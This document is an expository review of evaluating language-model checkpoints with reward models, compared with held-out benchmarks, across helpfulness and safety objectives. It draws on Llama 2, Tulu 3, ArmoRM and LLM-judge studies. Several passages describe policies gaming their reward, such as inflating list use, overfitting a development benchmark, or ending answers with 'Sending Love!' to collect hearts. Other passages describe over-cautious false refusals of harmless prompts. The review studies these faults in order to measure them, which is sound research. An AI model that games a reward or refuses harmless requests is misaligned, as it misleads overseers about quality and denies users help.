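# Judging language models by reward models alone: tracking several objectives without external benchmarks

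## Reward models, benchmarks and measurement on several objectives

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher the better people would judge the answer to be. Developers of large language models use these scores to train their systems and to check whether training is working, since the scores take little effort to produce and are available throughout training. Researchers disagree about how far developers can rely on the scores to check progress without any test from outside the training process. The question is harder when a system has to improve in several respects at once, for instance by becoming more helpful to ordinary users and less willing to assist with a crime.

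Suppose a developer trains a language model for a thousand steps, saves a copy every hundred, and must pick one of the ten copies to release. Researchers call the model in training the policy and each saved copy a checkpoint. The developer can compare the checkpoints by reward score or on a held-out benchmark. To compute the reward score, the developer has each checkpoint answer a few hundred prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and averages the results. This works on any prompt and needs no answer key. A held-out benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with its own scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with known solutions, that the developer has not used to train either the policy or the reward model.

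Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three small language models on mathematics, saved ten checkpoints in each run and compared several rules for picking one. No simple rule was best in every case. For one of the models, Falcon3-1B, the checkpoint with the best average training reward solved 2.9 percent of a set of undergraduate problems, while the last checkpoint solved 4.8 percent. On a set of competition problems, the checkpoint with the best reward did better, solving 18.5 percent against 17.5. The gaps are small and the runs noisy, so no single figure is strong evidence. But the reward in these runs was essentially accuracy on the training problems, and it still didn't reliably identify the best checkpoint. A learned reward model adds another source of error, because it only estimates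 what people prefer.

### Learning from comparisons

The usual raw material for a reward model is a large set of comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer then takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word, and adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the procedure from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns two scores, r1 and r2, into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

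P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or 73 percent, that the labeller prefers the first. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer that scored 2.0 and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one. In the second case, the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

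Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 1, so the probability stays at 73 percent and the penalty doesn't change. Nothing in the training fixes where zero lies, so a score of 2.0 or −3 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good or bad. Percentage gains are meaningless for the same reason. A rise from 1.2 to 1.6 is about 33 percent, but if 5 is added to both scores, the same rise is from 6.2 to 6.6, or about 6 percent.

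*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a constant to a reward model's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The training data only compare two answers to the same prompt, so training gives meaning only to the difference between their scores. A poem that scores 3.1 is therefore not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 1.4.

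The unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect the developer's comparison of the ten checkpoints if every checkpoint answers the same prompts. The constants contribute equally to every checkpoint's average, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from another. If the developer switches to new prompts at step 500, the constants no longer cancel, and the curve can jump even though the policy has not changed. Replacing the reward model halfway through has the same effect.

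In practice, the zero of a reward model's scores is not completely arbitrary, because the raw scores hold some information about which prompts drew good answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled answers to 378 prompts, had six reward models each pick the top-scoring 30 percent of the whole pool, and looked up how helpful human raters had found the selected answers. The average was between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random pick. The paper then subtracted from each score the reward model's average for other answers to the same prompt. This keeps every ranking within a prompt the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

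Counting on that information would be unwise, though. In a further experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. The version without the target ranked answers within a prompt slightly better (76.1 percent of pairs right, against 75.3) but chose worse answers across prompts, a loss that a developer checking only the within-prompt rankings would miss.

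The standard test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one correct and two that wrongly replace superposition with entanglement. The correct one scored 4.48, a wrong one that differed from it by a single word scored 4.47, and a longer wrong one scored 4.66. Of the two pairs that contain the correct answer, the reward model ranked the first correctly by 0.01 points and the second incorrectly, apparently because of length. Its ranking accuracy on these two pairs is 50 percent, since the measure counts a correct ranking in full however small the margin.

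### One tool with two jobs

A reward model is used first to supply the training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the method in three steps: fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score highly. A developer can also use the score without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Because all n answers respond to the same prompt, the score's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which one is chosen.

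Training moves a policy's answers away from those the starting policy would have given, and developers commonly measure how far with the KL divergence. This is the sum, over every possible answer, of the new policy's probability of giving that answer multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between this probability and the starting policy's. If a prompt has just two possible answers, which the starting policy gives equally often, and training changes the split to 90–10, the KL divergence is about 0.37. If nothing had changed, it would be 0. A change from a 90–10 split to an even one would give 0.51, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though practitioners tend to speak of it as one. Developers can't list every possible answer to a real prompt, so they estimate the sum from samples. During training they usually subtract some multiple of the KL divergence from the reward,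 which keeps the policy near its starting point. Lambert adds that a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model.

Researchers also use reward models to measure the quality of answers. The proxy reward is the score that training or best-of-n selection pushes up. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy stands for, roughly what people would say of the answers if asked. Since researchers can't ask people about every answer, they often use a larger reward model in place of people in experiments. Ground truth is a judgement that doesn't come from a reward model, such as a known correct answer, a passed test or a human rating. With enough training pressure, the proxy reward can keep rising after the gold reward has begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization.

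A held-out benchmark provides ground truth only while it stays held out. Lambert describes labs that deliberately improve their models on some evaluations and reserve others as a true test, without disclosing which are which.

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models hardly differ from ordinary evaluation metrics. Both score the quality of generated text, and both are good to the extent that they agree with careful human raters. The history supports this, since researchers used metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning before anyone trained reward models for text. Those metrics counted words shared with a reference translation or summary, and the result was garbled text that scored well. BLEURT, a later metric that compares meaning, was tested as a metric before other researchers tried it as a reward.

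Gehrmann attributes the separation between reward models and metrics mostly to the sociology of research. He sampled up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025 and traced their citations. Almost 40 percent of the citations in papers on reward models went to work on rewards and reinforcement learning, while citations between that field and the field of metrics stayed below 10 percent. He also ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on a test for reward models whose makers had called for more sophisticated methods without trying any such metric. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the better of two translations 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, a vastly larger general model. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi scored 59 percent and GPT-4o 77 percent. The results show that the test's makers had left out an obvious competitor, but one clear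 win in four language directions doesn't show that metrics are better scorers.

Gehrmann concludes that of the scorers used for training and those used for evaluation, "one cannot be used to replace the other". He appeals to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. On this view, the two kinds of scorer are built the same way but differ in how they have been used. A score that training has pushed up for a thousand steps is different evidence from a score that training never touched, even if the same kind of network produced both. For that reason, some developers keep a held-out reward model that they use only for evaluation.

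### Scoring several objectives

So far each answer has had one score, but a developer who cares about both helpfulness and safety needs at least two. Each answer then has a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per objective. There are two ways to get this vector.

The developer can train a separate reward model for each objective. One reason to do so is that skill at one kind of judgement doesn't guarantee skill at another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared five well-regarded reward models on safety and on everyday moral norms. Eurus-RM-7B was the best of the five on moral norms, judging 95 percent of pairs correctly, but the worst on safety, at 84 percent. The model that scored highest on RewardBench, the standard general test, was not the best at either.

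The other way is to use a single network with several outputs. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, ArmoRM, which is built on an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It predicts 19 attributes, of which five come from one dataset of human ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), five concern computer code, and one concerns safety. Helpfulness appears twice because human annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, under different rules, and Wang and colleagues saw no good reason to treat the two ratings as the same.

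Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's 19 outputs to predict absolute ratings, which they first put on a common scale from 0 to 1. They chose ratings over comparisons because comparisons discard information. For example, a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 yields the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Absolute ratings also make a score of zero meaningful, at least to the extent that the raters used their scale consistently. However, the outputs are less independent than their names suggest. Most of them rose and fell with verbosity, so longer answers also tended to score higher on helpfulness and correctness. To cancel this correlation, Wang and colleagues had to subtract a share of the verbosity score from each of the other scores.

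### Weights and the Pareto front

To decide which checkpoint to release, a developer usually combines the vector of scores into one number, a step called scalarization. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) gives the common form, a weighted sum of the objectives' average scores minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A developer comparing finished checkpoints can leave out the penalty.

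Suppose that between two checkpoints the average helpfulness score goes from 1.2 to 1.6 and the average safety score from 0.9 to 0.7.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 0.88 |

The model's overall score improves if helpfulness and safety have equal weights, but gets worse if helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8. The weighted gain and loss cancel when helpfulness has a weight of one third, because the model gained 0.4 on helpfulness and lost 0.2 on safety. Measuring the two checkpoints cannot determine whether the weight should be above or below one third, since that depends on how much safety the developer is willing to give up for a given gain in helpfulness.

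The result also depends on the units each reward model uses. Suppose the developer had used another safety model with the same rankings but a scale ten times as wide, so that safety goes from 9 to 7. Equal weights now give 5.1 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.3 for the later one, so the improvement now looks like a decline. Scales differ this much in practice. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for looking inside reward models, reports typical score gaps between paired answers of 4 to 10 units for a popular model called Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. In an equally weighted sum of the two, ArmoRM would have almost no effect. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoid the problem by comparing only how often each reward model ranks a pair correctly or leans one way, not the size of its score gaps. A developer who wants a weighted sum has to rescale the scores first, and choosing how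 to rescale them amounts to choosing the weights.

Fixed weights also apply the same trade-off to every prompt, which seems wrong for questions as different as one about algebra and one about explosives. In ArmoRM, a second small network sets the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for a lot in the question about explosives and for little in the one about algebra. This makes the trade-off harder to see, because a single pair of numbers no longer describes it.

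According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of training on several objectives combine the objectives into one number in some such way. Some change the weights during training, and others use the Tchebycheff method, which focuses on the objective furthest below its ideal value. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that people hold conflicting objectives "with no natural scalarization", and proposes maximizing one objective while keeping the others above a floor. A safety floor of 0.8 would rule out the later checkpoint in the example, however helpful it is. But when the scores come from comparisons, their zero is arbitrary and 0.8 is meaningless by itself, so the developer would have to set the floor relative to something, such as the starting policy's score on the same prompts.

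The developer can also keep the scores separate. A checkpoint is on the Pareto front if no other available checkpoint beats it on one objective without doing worse on another. Both checkpoints in the example are on the front, since one is more helpful and the other safer. A checkpoint with 1.1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety would not be on the front, and the developer could delete it without deciding how to weight the objectives. The units do not matter because the comparison uses only the order of the scores on each objective.

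*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that when all weights are positive, the model with the highest weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front. If another model were better on one objective and no worse on the rest, its sum would be higher. This is no longer guaranteed if safety has a weight of zero, because a model can then have the highest sum even if another model is safer and equally good on the other objectives.

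A checkpoint can be on the Pareto front even if no choice of weights selects it. For example, a third checkpoint that scored 1.35 for helpfulness and 0.78 for safety would be on the front, because neither of the other two beats it on both objectives. But it would outscore the safer checkpoint only if the helpfulness weight were above 0.44, and the more helpful one only if that weight were below 0.24. No weights satisfy both conditions, although a developer looking for a compromise might want this checkpoint. The front often contains several candidates and doesn't choose between them. Researchers therefore sometimes summarize it with a single number, the hypervolume, which grows as the front moves outward.

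### Three views

Using weights, floors or fronts means taking the reward scores as given, and opinions differ on how much a developer can rely on those scores. One view is that reward scores, tracked on each objective throughout training, can replace external benchmarks, often more cheaply and in finer detail. Another is that only held-out benchmarks, whatever their faults, can show whether the policy has really improved. A third is that developers should rely mainly on reward scores and use a small set of human labels to estimate and correct errors in the scores.

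## The case for tracking training with reward scores alone

The view that reward scores can replace external benchmarks requires only that the scores rank the checkpoints of one training run correctly on each objective. This is a much weaker requirement than measuring how good a model is in absolute terms, and most of the case for the view depends on that difference.

### Cost and coverage

A reward model can compare ten checkpoints on 500 prompts by scoring 5,000 answers while training continues. People are much slower. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared their chat model with its rivals on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt. That is some 12,000 judgements for one pair of models, and few developers could collect that many every hundred steps.

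Feedback from users is easy to collect, but users rarely give it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would mark an answer with a heart. The model gives every answer a score, whereas users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about one message in a thousand. A million messages therefore yield around 1,000 hearts. If a new version earned 10 percent more, the difference of 100 would be only about twice the random variation expected between two such samples.

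Scoring takes even less compute when the checkpoints are close together. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring What Matters* that a comparison needs only the differences between scores. If two checkpoints give the same answer to a prompt, the difference is zero, so the answer doesn't need to be scored. Checkpoints that draw their answers independently rarely produce the same text, so the method makes them share answers where possible. Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives an answer 50 percent of the time and the later one 40 percent. When the earlier checkpoint gives that answer, the method reuses it for the later one 80 percent of the time. Otherwise it draws from the answers that have become more likely. Each checkpoint still gives every answer as often as it would alone. In three training runs of a small model, the method cut the total compute for generating and scoring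 answers by 46 to 51 percent at the same precision. The scorer was an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers.

Reward scores also cover work that has no answer key, such as a letter of condolence or a refusal to write a scam email. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, point out that users can strongly prefer a chat model trained on human feedback even when traditional benchmarks show almost no difference. A developer who watched only those benchmarks would conclude that the training had achieved little.

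Choosing checkpoints by reward also keeps the benchmarks held out. *PragReST* (2026), which trained language models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step, scored each one with the training reward on a fixed set of fresh questions, and picked the best. It reported results on four benchmarks, none of which it used to choose the checkpoint. This supports saving benchmarks until the end, though, rather than doing without them.

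### Why nearby checkpoints are easier to compare

When a developer compares two versions of the same system, some of the reward model's faults cancel, including the arbitrary constant for each prompt and any bias that affects both versions equally. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 points too much to any answer that contains a bulleted list, and both versions use lists in 60 percent of their answers. Both averages are then 0.18 too high, but the difference between them is unaffected. Biases cancel less in comparisons between different companies' models, because those models' answers differ more in features such as list use.

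Random errors don't cancel in this way, but the developer can average them out by scoring more prompts. These errors are large when the two answers are similar. Touvron and colleagues' helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7 percent of pairs correctly when people had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7 percent when people had found the difference negligible or were unsure. Suppose a later checkpoint gives the better answer on 60 percent of prompts, and a reward model has a 55 percent chance of ranking each pair correctly. If its errors are independent, it will score the later checkpoint's answer higher on 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 51 percent, of prompts. Distinguishing 51 percent from 50 with the usual 95 percent confidence takes about 9,600 prompts, whereas a perfect judge would need about 100 to distinguish 60 percent from 50.

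Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, provide some support for tracking training with reward scores alone. They had five LLM judges decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Two small judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often disagreed with individual voters. But for 22 of 23 pairs of models, samples of 25 of their verdicts reliably picked the same winner as the full human vote. For eight of those pairs, it took at least twice as many human votes to do this, so the judges were less noisy than single voters. Another small judge, GPT-6 Luna, failed on 16 of the 23 pairs even with the largest samples. It favoured Anthropic's models much more than human voters did, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove such a bias.

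The argument therefore depends on whether the reward model's biases affect successive checkpoints equally. In the list example, training on the reward would teach the policy to write more lists. If the share of responses with lists rose from 60 to 90 percent, the later checkpoint would gain 0.09 points without being any better. A policy in training tends to move towards whatever its reward model overrates, so the biases cancel best between checkpoints that are still similar.

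Reward models have one advantage over LLM judges when the gaps between the models being compared are small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o Mini as a judge ten times on the same material and found that the uncertainty in the average scores was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so only the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers add noise.

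### How Meta chose among versions of Llama 2

Meta relied on reward scores in this way when it developed Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023. It trained the chat version, Llama 2-Chat, in successive rounds that produced RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared answers in weekly batches, and Meta used their choices to improve two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In most rounds, Meta used the reward model to pick answers by best-of-n, then fine-tuned the policy on them.

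Each round also produced several ablations, variants of the model trained with slightly different recipes. The team first chose among them by how much each had raised the scores from the latest reward models. People later checked only the major versions. Touvron and colleagues say this saved money and let them try changes faster.

The reward models were trained only on comparisons, so their scores for single answers might not have meant anything. To check, Touvron and colleagues collected test prompts for both objectives and had three annotators rate the quality of the answers on a seven-point scale. They report that the reward scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall, and conclude that a score can measure the quality of a single answer. This is useful evidence, but a reward model can track ratings on a seven-point scale quite well and still fail to separate two ablations that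 people would rate 5.0 and 5.1.

The team also worried that the scores would stop reflecting people's preferences once the policy had trained on them. To check for this, it used a more general reward model trained on a range of open-source preference data. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of their own scores diverging from human preferences, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. The check was not fully independent, because the in-house reward models were also trained partly on open-source comparisons.

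Meta used reward scores instead of human judgments to choose between ablations, but people still helped evaluate the models. When a new round of annotation began, annotators compared answers from the new model and its predecessor, so their choices also showed whether the new model was better. In all, Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues also used the two reward models to study the effect of safety training. They trained six variants on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding a different share of about 100,000 safety examples to each, from none to all. With more safety data, the average safety score rose considerably and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. A single combined score would also have risen, but it couldn't have shown that helpfulness held steady as safety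 improved.

By talking to the models, the team noticed that those trained with more safety data answered some innocent questions too cautiously. The team then trained a classifier to detect refusals and found that false refusals rose with the amount of safety data. They made up only about 0.05 percent of answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts, too few to shift an average noticeably. They were much more common on 210 prompts that merely looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. The team also found, by examining its answers, that RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme.

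Touvron and colleagues also tracked how often each version beat ChatGPT on a validation set of 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Because the in-house reward models might favour a policy trained on their scores, the team repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as judge. Human raters compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts.

| Judge | Prompts | Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
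|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 safety, 584 helpfulness | Ahead on both objectives after RLHF-V3, and by more than GPT-4 found |
| GPT-4 | The same | Wins more than 60 percent for the latest version |
| Human raters | About 4,000, helpfulness only | Wins 36 percent, ties 31.5 percent, loses 32.5 percent |

Excluding ties, human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat in about 53 percent of cases (36 of every 68.5). Its lead is largest with the reward models that supplied the training signal and smallest with people, as we would expect if the policy had learned to exploit some of the reward models' quirks. But the gap only suggests this, because the prompt sets differ and the human raters saw no prompts on coding or reasoning. The gap also doesn't show that Meta chose the wrong ablations, because the reward models could have favoured every version of Llama 2-Chat by the same amount and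 still ranked them correctly. To test that, Meta would have needed human ratings of the ablations it rejected.

### Ranking models without ground truth

A developer who doubts any single scorer can use several and try to work out which ones deserve the most weight. Xu and colleagues do this without human labels, by adding one number for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

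Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the qualities of the two models, and γₖ is how sensitive judge k is to differences in quality. If one model's quality is higher by 1, a judge with a γ of 3.5 will prefer it 97 percent of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 only 51 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated values close to these for real judges. Their method finds the qualities and γ values that together best fit all the verdicts, so a judge that seems to choose at random has almost no influence on the ranking.

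They tried the method on 20 models from the early days of Chatbot Arena, with ten LLM judges, and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9955. Three separate swaps between neighbours in a list of 20 would give the same value. When every judge had the same weight, the correlation was 0.9699.

However, the 20 models range from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, an early model with no chat training, and most judges can tell those two apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied strength can raise a rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. Suppose 20 models fall into five groups of four, and a judge orders the groups correctly but guesses at random within each group. Its rank correlation will still average 0.96. Checkpoints from the same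 run are like models in the same group, so a judge could get a correlation this high and still be useless for choosing between them.

The top two models in Xu and colleagues' ranking are hard to separate. GPT-4 has an estimated quality of 0.728 and Claude-v1 has 0.725, and both 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.51 to 0.94. With a gap of 0.003, a judge with a γ of 1 would prefer GPT-4 only 50.1 percent of the time. The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for their different γ values. If most of the judges overrated long answers, that shared bias could make them appear reliable.

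Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, measured how much harder it is to rank models of similar strength. They ranked 18 models with LLM judges and checked the order of each pair against Chatbot Arena, leaving out pairs that human votes hadn't clearly separated. Agreement was high overall but fell sharply for models of similar strength. With GPT-4o as judge and one widely used set of prompts, it fell by 25 points for models whose Arena ratings were about 40 points apart, similar to the gap between Qwen1.5-72B and an early GPT-4. Gao and colleagues mention comparing checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model as a common use of such rankings. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already reported very low correlations for metrics of summary quality when the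 systems differed only slightly.

Newer judges still have this problem. Han and Kim compared their judges' rankings of nine models with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, a stricter rank correlation that counts the pairs in the wrong order. Tau ranged from 0.17 (15 of the 36 pairs reversed) to 0.89 (2 reversed), with a median of 0.67. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite came closest to the human ranking, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 5.5, so picking the most capable model wouldn't have given a developer the best judge.

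All these studies compare separate models, often from different companies, so they don't show how well reward scores rank checkpoints from a single run. Biases should cancel better between such checkpoints, but the differences in quality are also smaller.

### Reward scores in recent practice

The closest recent counterpart to Llama 2's procedure also comes from Meta. Han and colleagues took ten successive versions of a chat model that had been through live tests and computed each version's average score from their heart-reaction model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. These scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. With only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, but even that would be useful. Han and colleagues propose using the score to hold back the release of any version expected to earn fewer hearts.

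This is stronger support for the view than a ranking that runs from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B. But the versions in this test had not been trained directly on the heart score, so the test doesn't show whether the score stays reliable when models are trained to raise it. The score also predicts hearts, which users give mostly for a warm tone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

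Han and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in the weight given to the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per model, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller heart weight and 28 percent with the larger, matching the order predicted from the reward scores. Helpfulness scores fell further as the heart weight increased, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in both cases. A developer could not have seen this trade-off from the heart score alone. Han and colleagues also found that too much optimization for hearts could teach a model to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which a developer watching only the heart score would have mistaken for progress.

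Some researchers select checkpoints by reward score alone. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) samples 32 answers from each checkpoint for each of 128 validation prompts, scores them with a reward model, and selects the checkpoint with the highest average over the ten best answers per prompt. That suits the study because it reports its results as best-of-n scores from the reward model. A developer who wants to satisfy users can't assume that the highest-scoring checkpoint is the best one. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule that needs no validation set. It averages the rewards already produced during training, but only over the few percent of recent questions on which the policy was least certain.

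According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere used reward models to score answers and build training data for its Command A model, but it chose the final training method for instruction following based on performance across evaluation tasks.

### The conditions that reward tracking needs

Reward scores are most reliable when the reward model was trained on answers like the ones it scores. As a policy improves, its answers change, and Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly, so they collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. Cohere likewise based its reward models on the most recent Command A checkpoints. But a developer who updates the reward model has to score the earlier checkpoints again. Each update also requires new labels, so tracking by reward is cheap mainly for developers who already pay for a steady supply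 of human comparisons.

Optimization has to stay modest as well. Llama 2's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted only 200 to 400 iterations, with a penalty on KL divergence. Han and colleagues also used such a penalty, and chose the best of only four answers at a time. These limits lower the risk of overoptimization and let more of the reward model's biases cancel out between checkpoints.

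Finally, the prompts have to resemble those the reward model was trained on. Llama 2's safety reward model ranked 64.5 percent of pairs correctly on safety prompts but only 56.2 percent on helpfulness prompts, where the helpfulness model ranked 63.2 percent correctly. Han and colleagues also found it important to give each reward model prompts from its own domain. A developer who follows this advice scores safety on hostile prompts and helpfulness on ordinary ones, and can miss faults that appear on other kinds of prompts. Llama 2-Chat's false refusals were such a fault, since a harmless question containing the word "bomb" is neither an attack nor a typical request.

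## The case for held-out benchmarks, and their faults

The argument that only held-out benchmarks can show real improvement rests on their independence from training. Training makes a policy produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. A benchmark has errors too, but a policy that has never trained on it has had no chance to learn to exploit them. If the reward score rises and the benchmark score doesn't, the developer may have found a problem that more scores from the same reward model could not have revealed.

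### Why a second measure helps

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a developer selects answers that score 2 points above average, the expected gain in true quality is only 1 point, and the other point comes from error.

If a second measure's errors were unrelated to the reward model's, its score would rise by 1 on average, which is the real gain. If its errors were as large as the reward model's and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, its score would rise by 1.5. If the errors were identical, its score would rise by 2 and add no information. Even large errors do little harm if they are unrelated to the reward model's, because the developer can average them out over many questions, so the second measure doesn't have to be more accurate than the reward model.

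A set of mathematics problems, for example, gives no credit for bulleted lists, so a policy that earned 0.09 points of reward by writing more lists would gain nothing on it. The reward and the benchmark score can even move in opposite directions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

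A benchmark can depend on the same signals as the reward model even if its questions are kept out of the training data. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use evaluation metrics to generate training data for reward models. A policy trained on such a reward model has learned indirectly from the metric, so a high score on that metric is weak evidence of quality. Scoring with an answer key or by running code avoids this problem. But a benchmark can still miss the same failures as the reward model, such as false refusals, if neither the benchmark nor the reward model's training data includes harmless questions that look dangerous.

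### Development and unseen suites

A benchmark also loses independence when developers repeatedly use it to make decisions. If a team tries 50 mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, the benchmark has shaped the model even if none of its questions were in the training data. Careful teams therefore use one set of tests to make decisions and another to check the result.

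*AIPO* (2026), which trains language models to reason, holds back part of its training corpus, tests the policy on that part every 10 steps, and picks the checkpoint that does best there. It does not use the test sets to make this choice. The paper applies the same rule to every method it compares, so no method gains from a more favourable choice of checkpoint.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used a development benchmark for each of five skills to guide decisions, and an unseen one, designed through a separate process, to check for overfitting afterwards. The development benchmark for following instructions was IFEval, which has 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check. For the unseen benchmark, IFEval-OOD, the team wrote 52 other constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

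The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after fine-tuning on example answers, and then after preference training and reinforcement learning.

| Skill | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 65.9 to 68.2 | 31.9 to 35.7 |
| Reasoning | 67.9 to 66.0 | 56.2 to 59.3 |
| Mathematics | 31.5 to 43.7 | 32.3 to 35.4 |
| Coding | 86.2 to 83.9 | 11.5 to 7.4 |
| Following instructions | 72.8 to 82.4 | 17.6 to 24.3 |
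| Average | 64.9 to 68.8 | 29.9 to 32.4 |

Both averages rose, so the later stages improved the model overall. But in mathematics the gain was 12.2 points on the development benchmark and only 3.1 on the unseen one. *Tulu 3* attributes this mainly to formatting. The development benchmark often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models kept using it even when not asked to. This often interfered with their reasoning and also caused the program that extracts the final answer to fail. *Tulu 3* also says that the later stages improved coding on the unseen benchmark, but this is true only of the larger model, with 70 billion parameters. The smaller model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4 percent, or from 17 solved problems to 11 out of only 148.

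The clearest case of overfitting comes from an experiment in which the team left out some of its synthetic training data, generated around invented personas. Without the data, the fine-tuned model's score on IFEval, the benchmark that guided development, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Its score on IFEval-OOD, a similar benchmark with different constraints, barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. A team that watched only IFEval would have concluded that the data made the model much better at following instructions in general.

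Separate benchmarks also help when a developer has several objectives. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over the five skills rose by 3.9 points, but its average over six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 85.5. More than half of that fall came from one set of jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model break its rules, on which the safety score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them, the model's score rose from 90.4 to 93.3. XSTest tests for the kind of false refusal that Llama 2's developers had first noticed by talking to their models.

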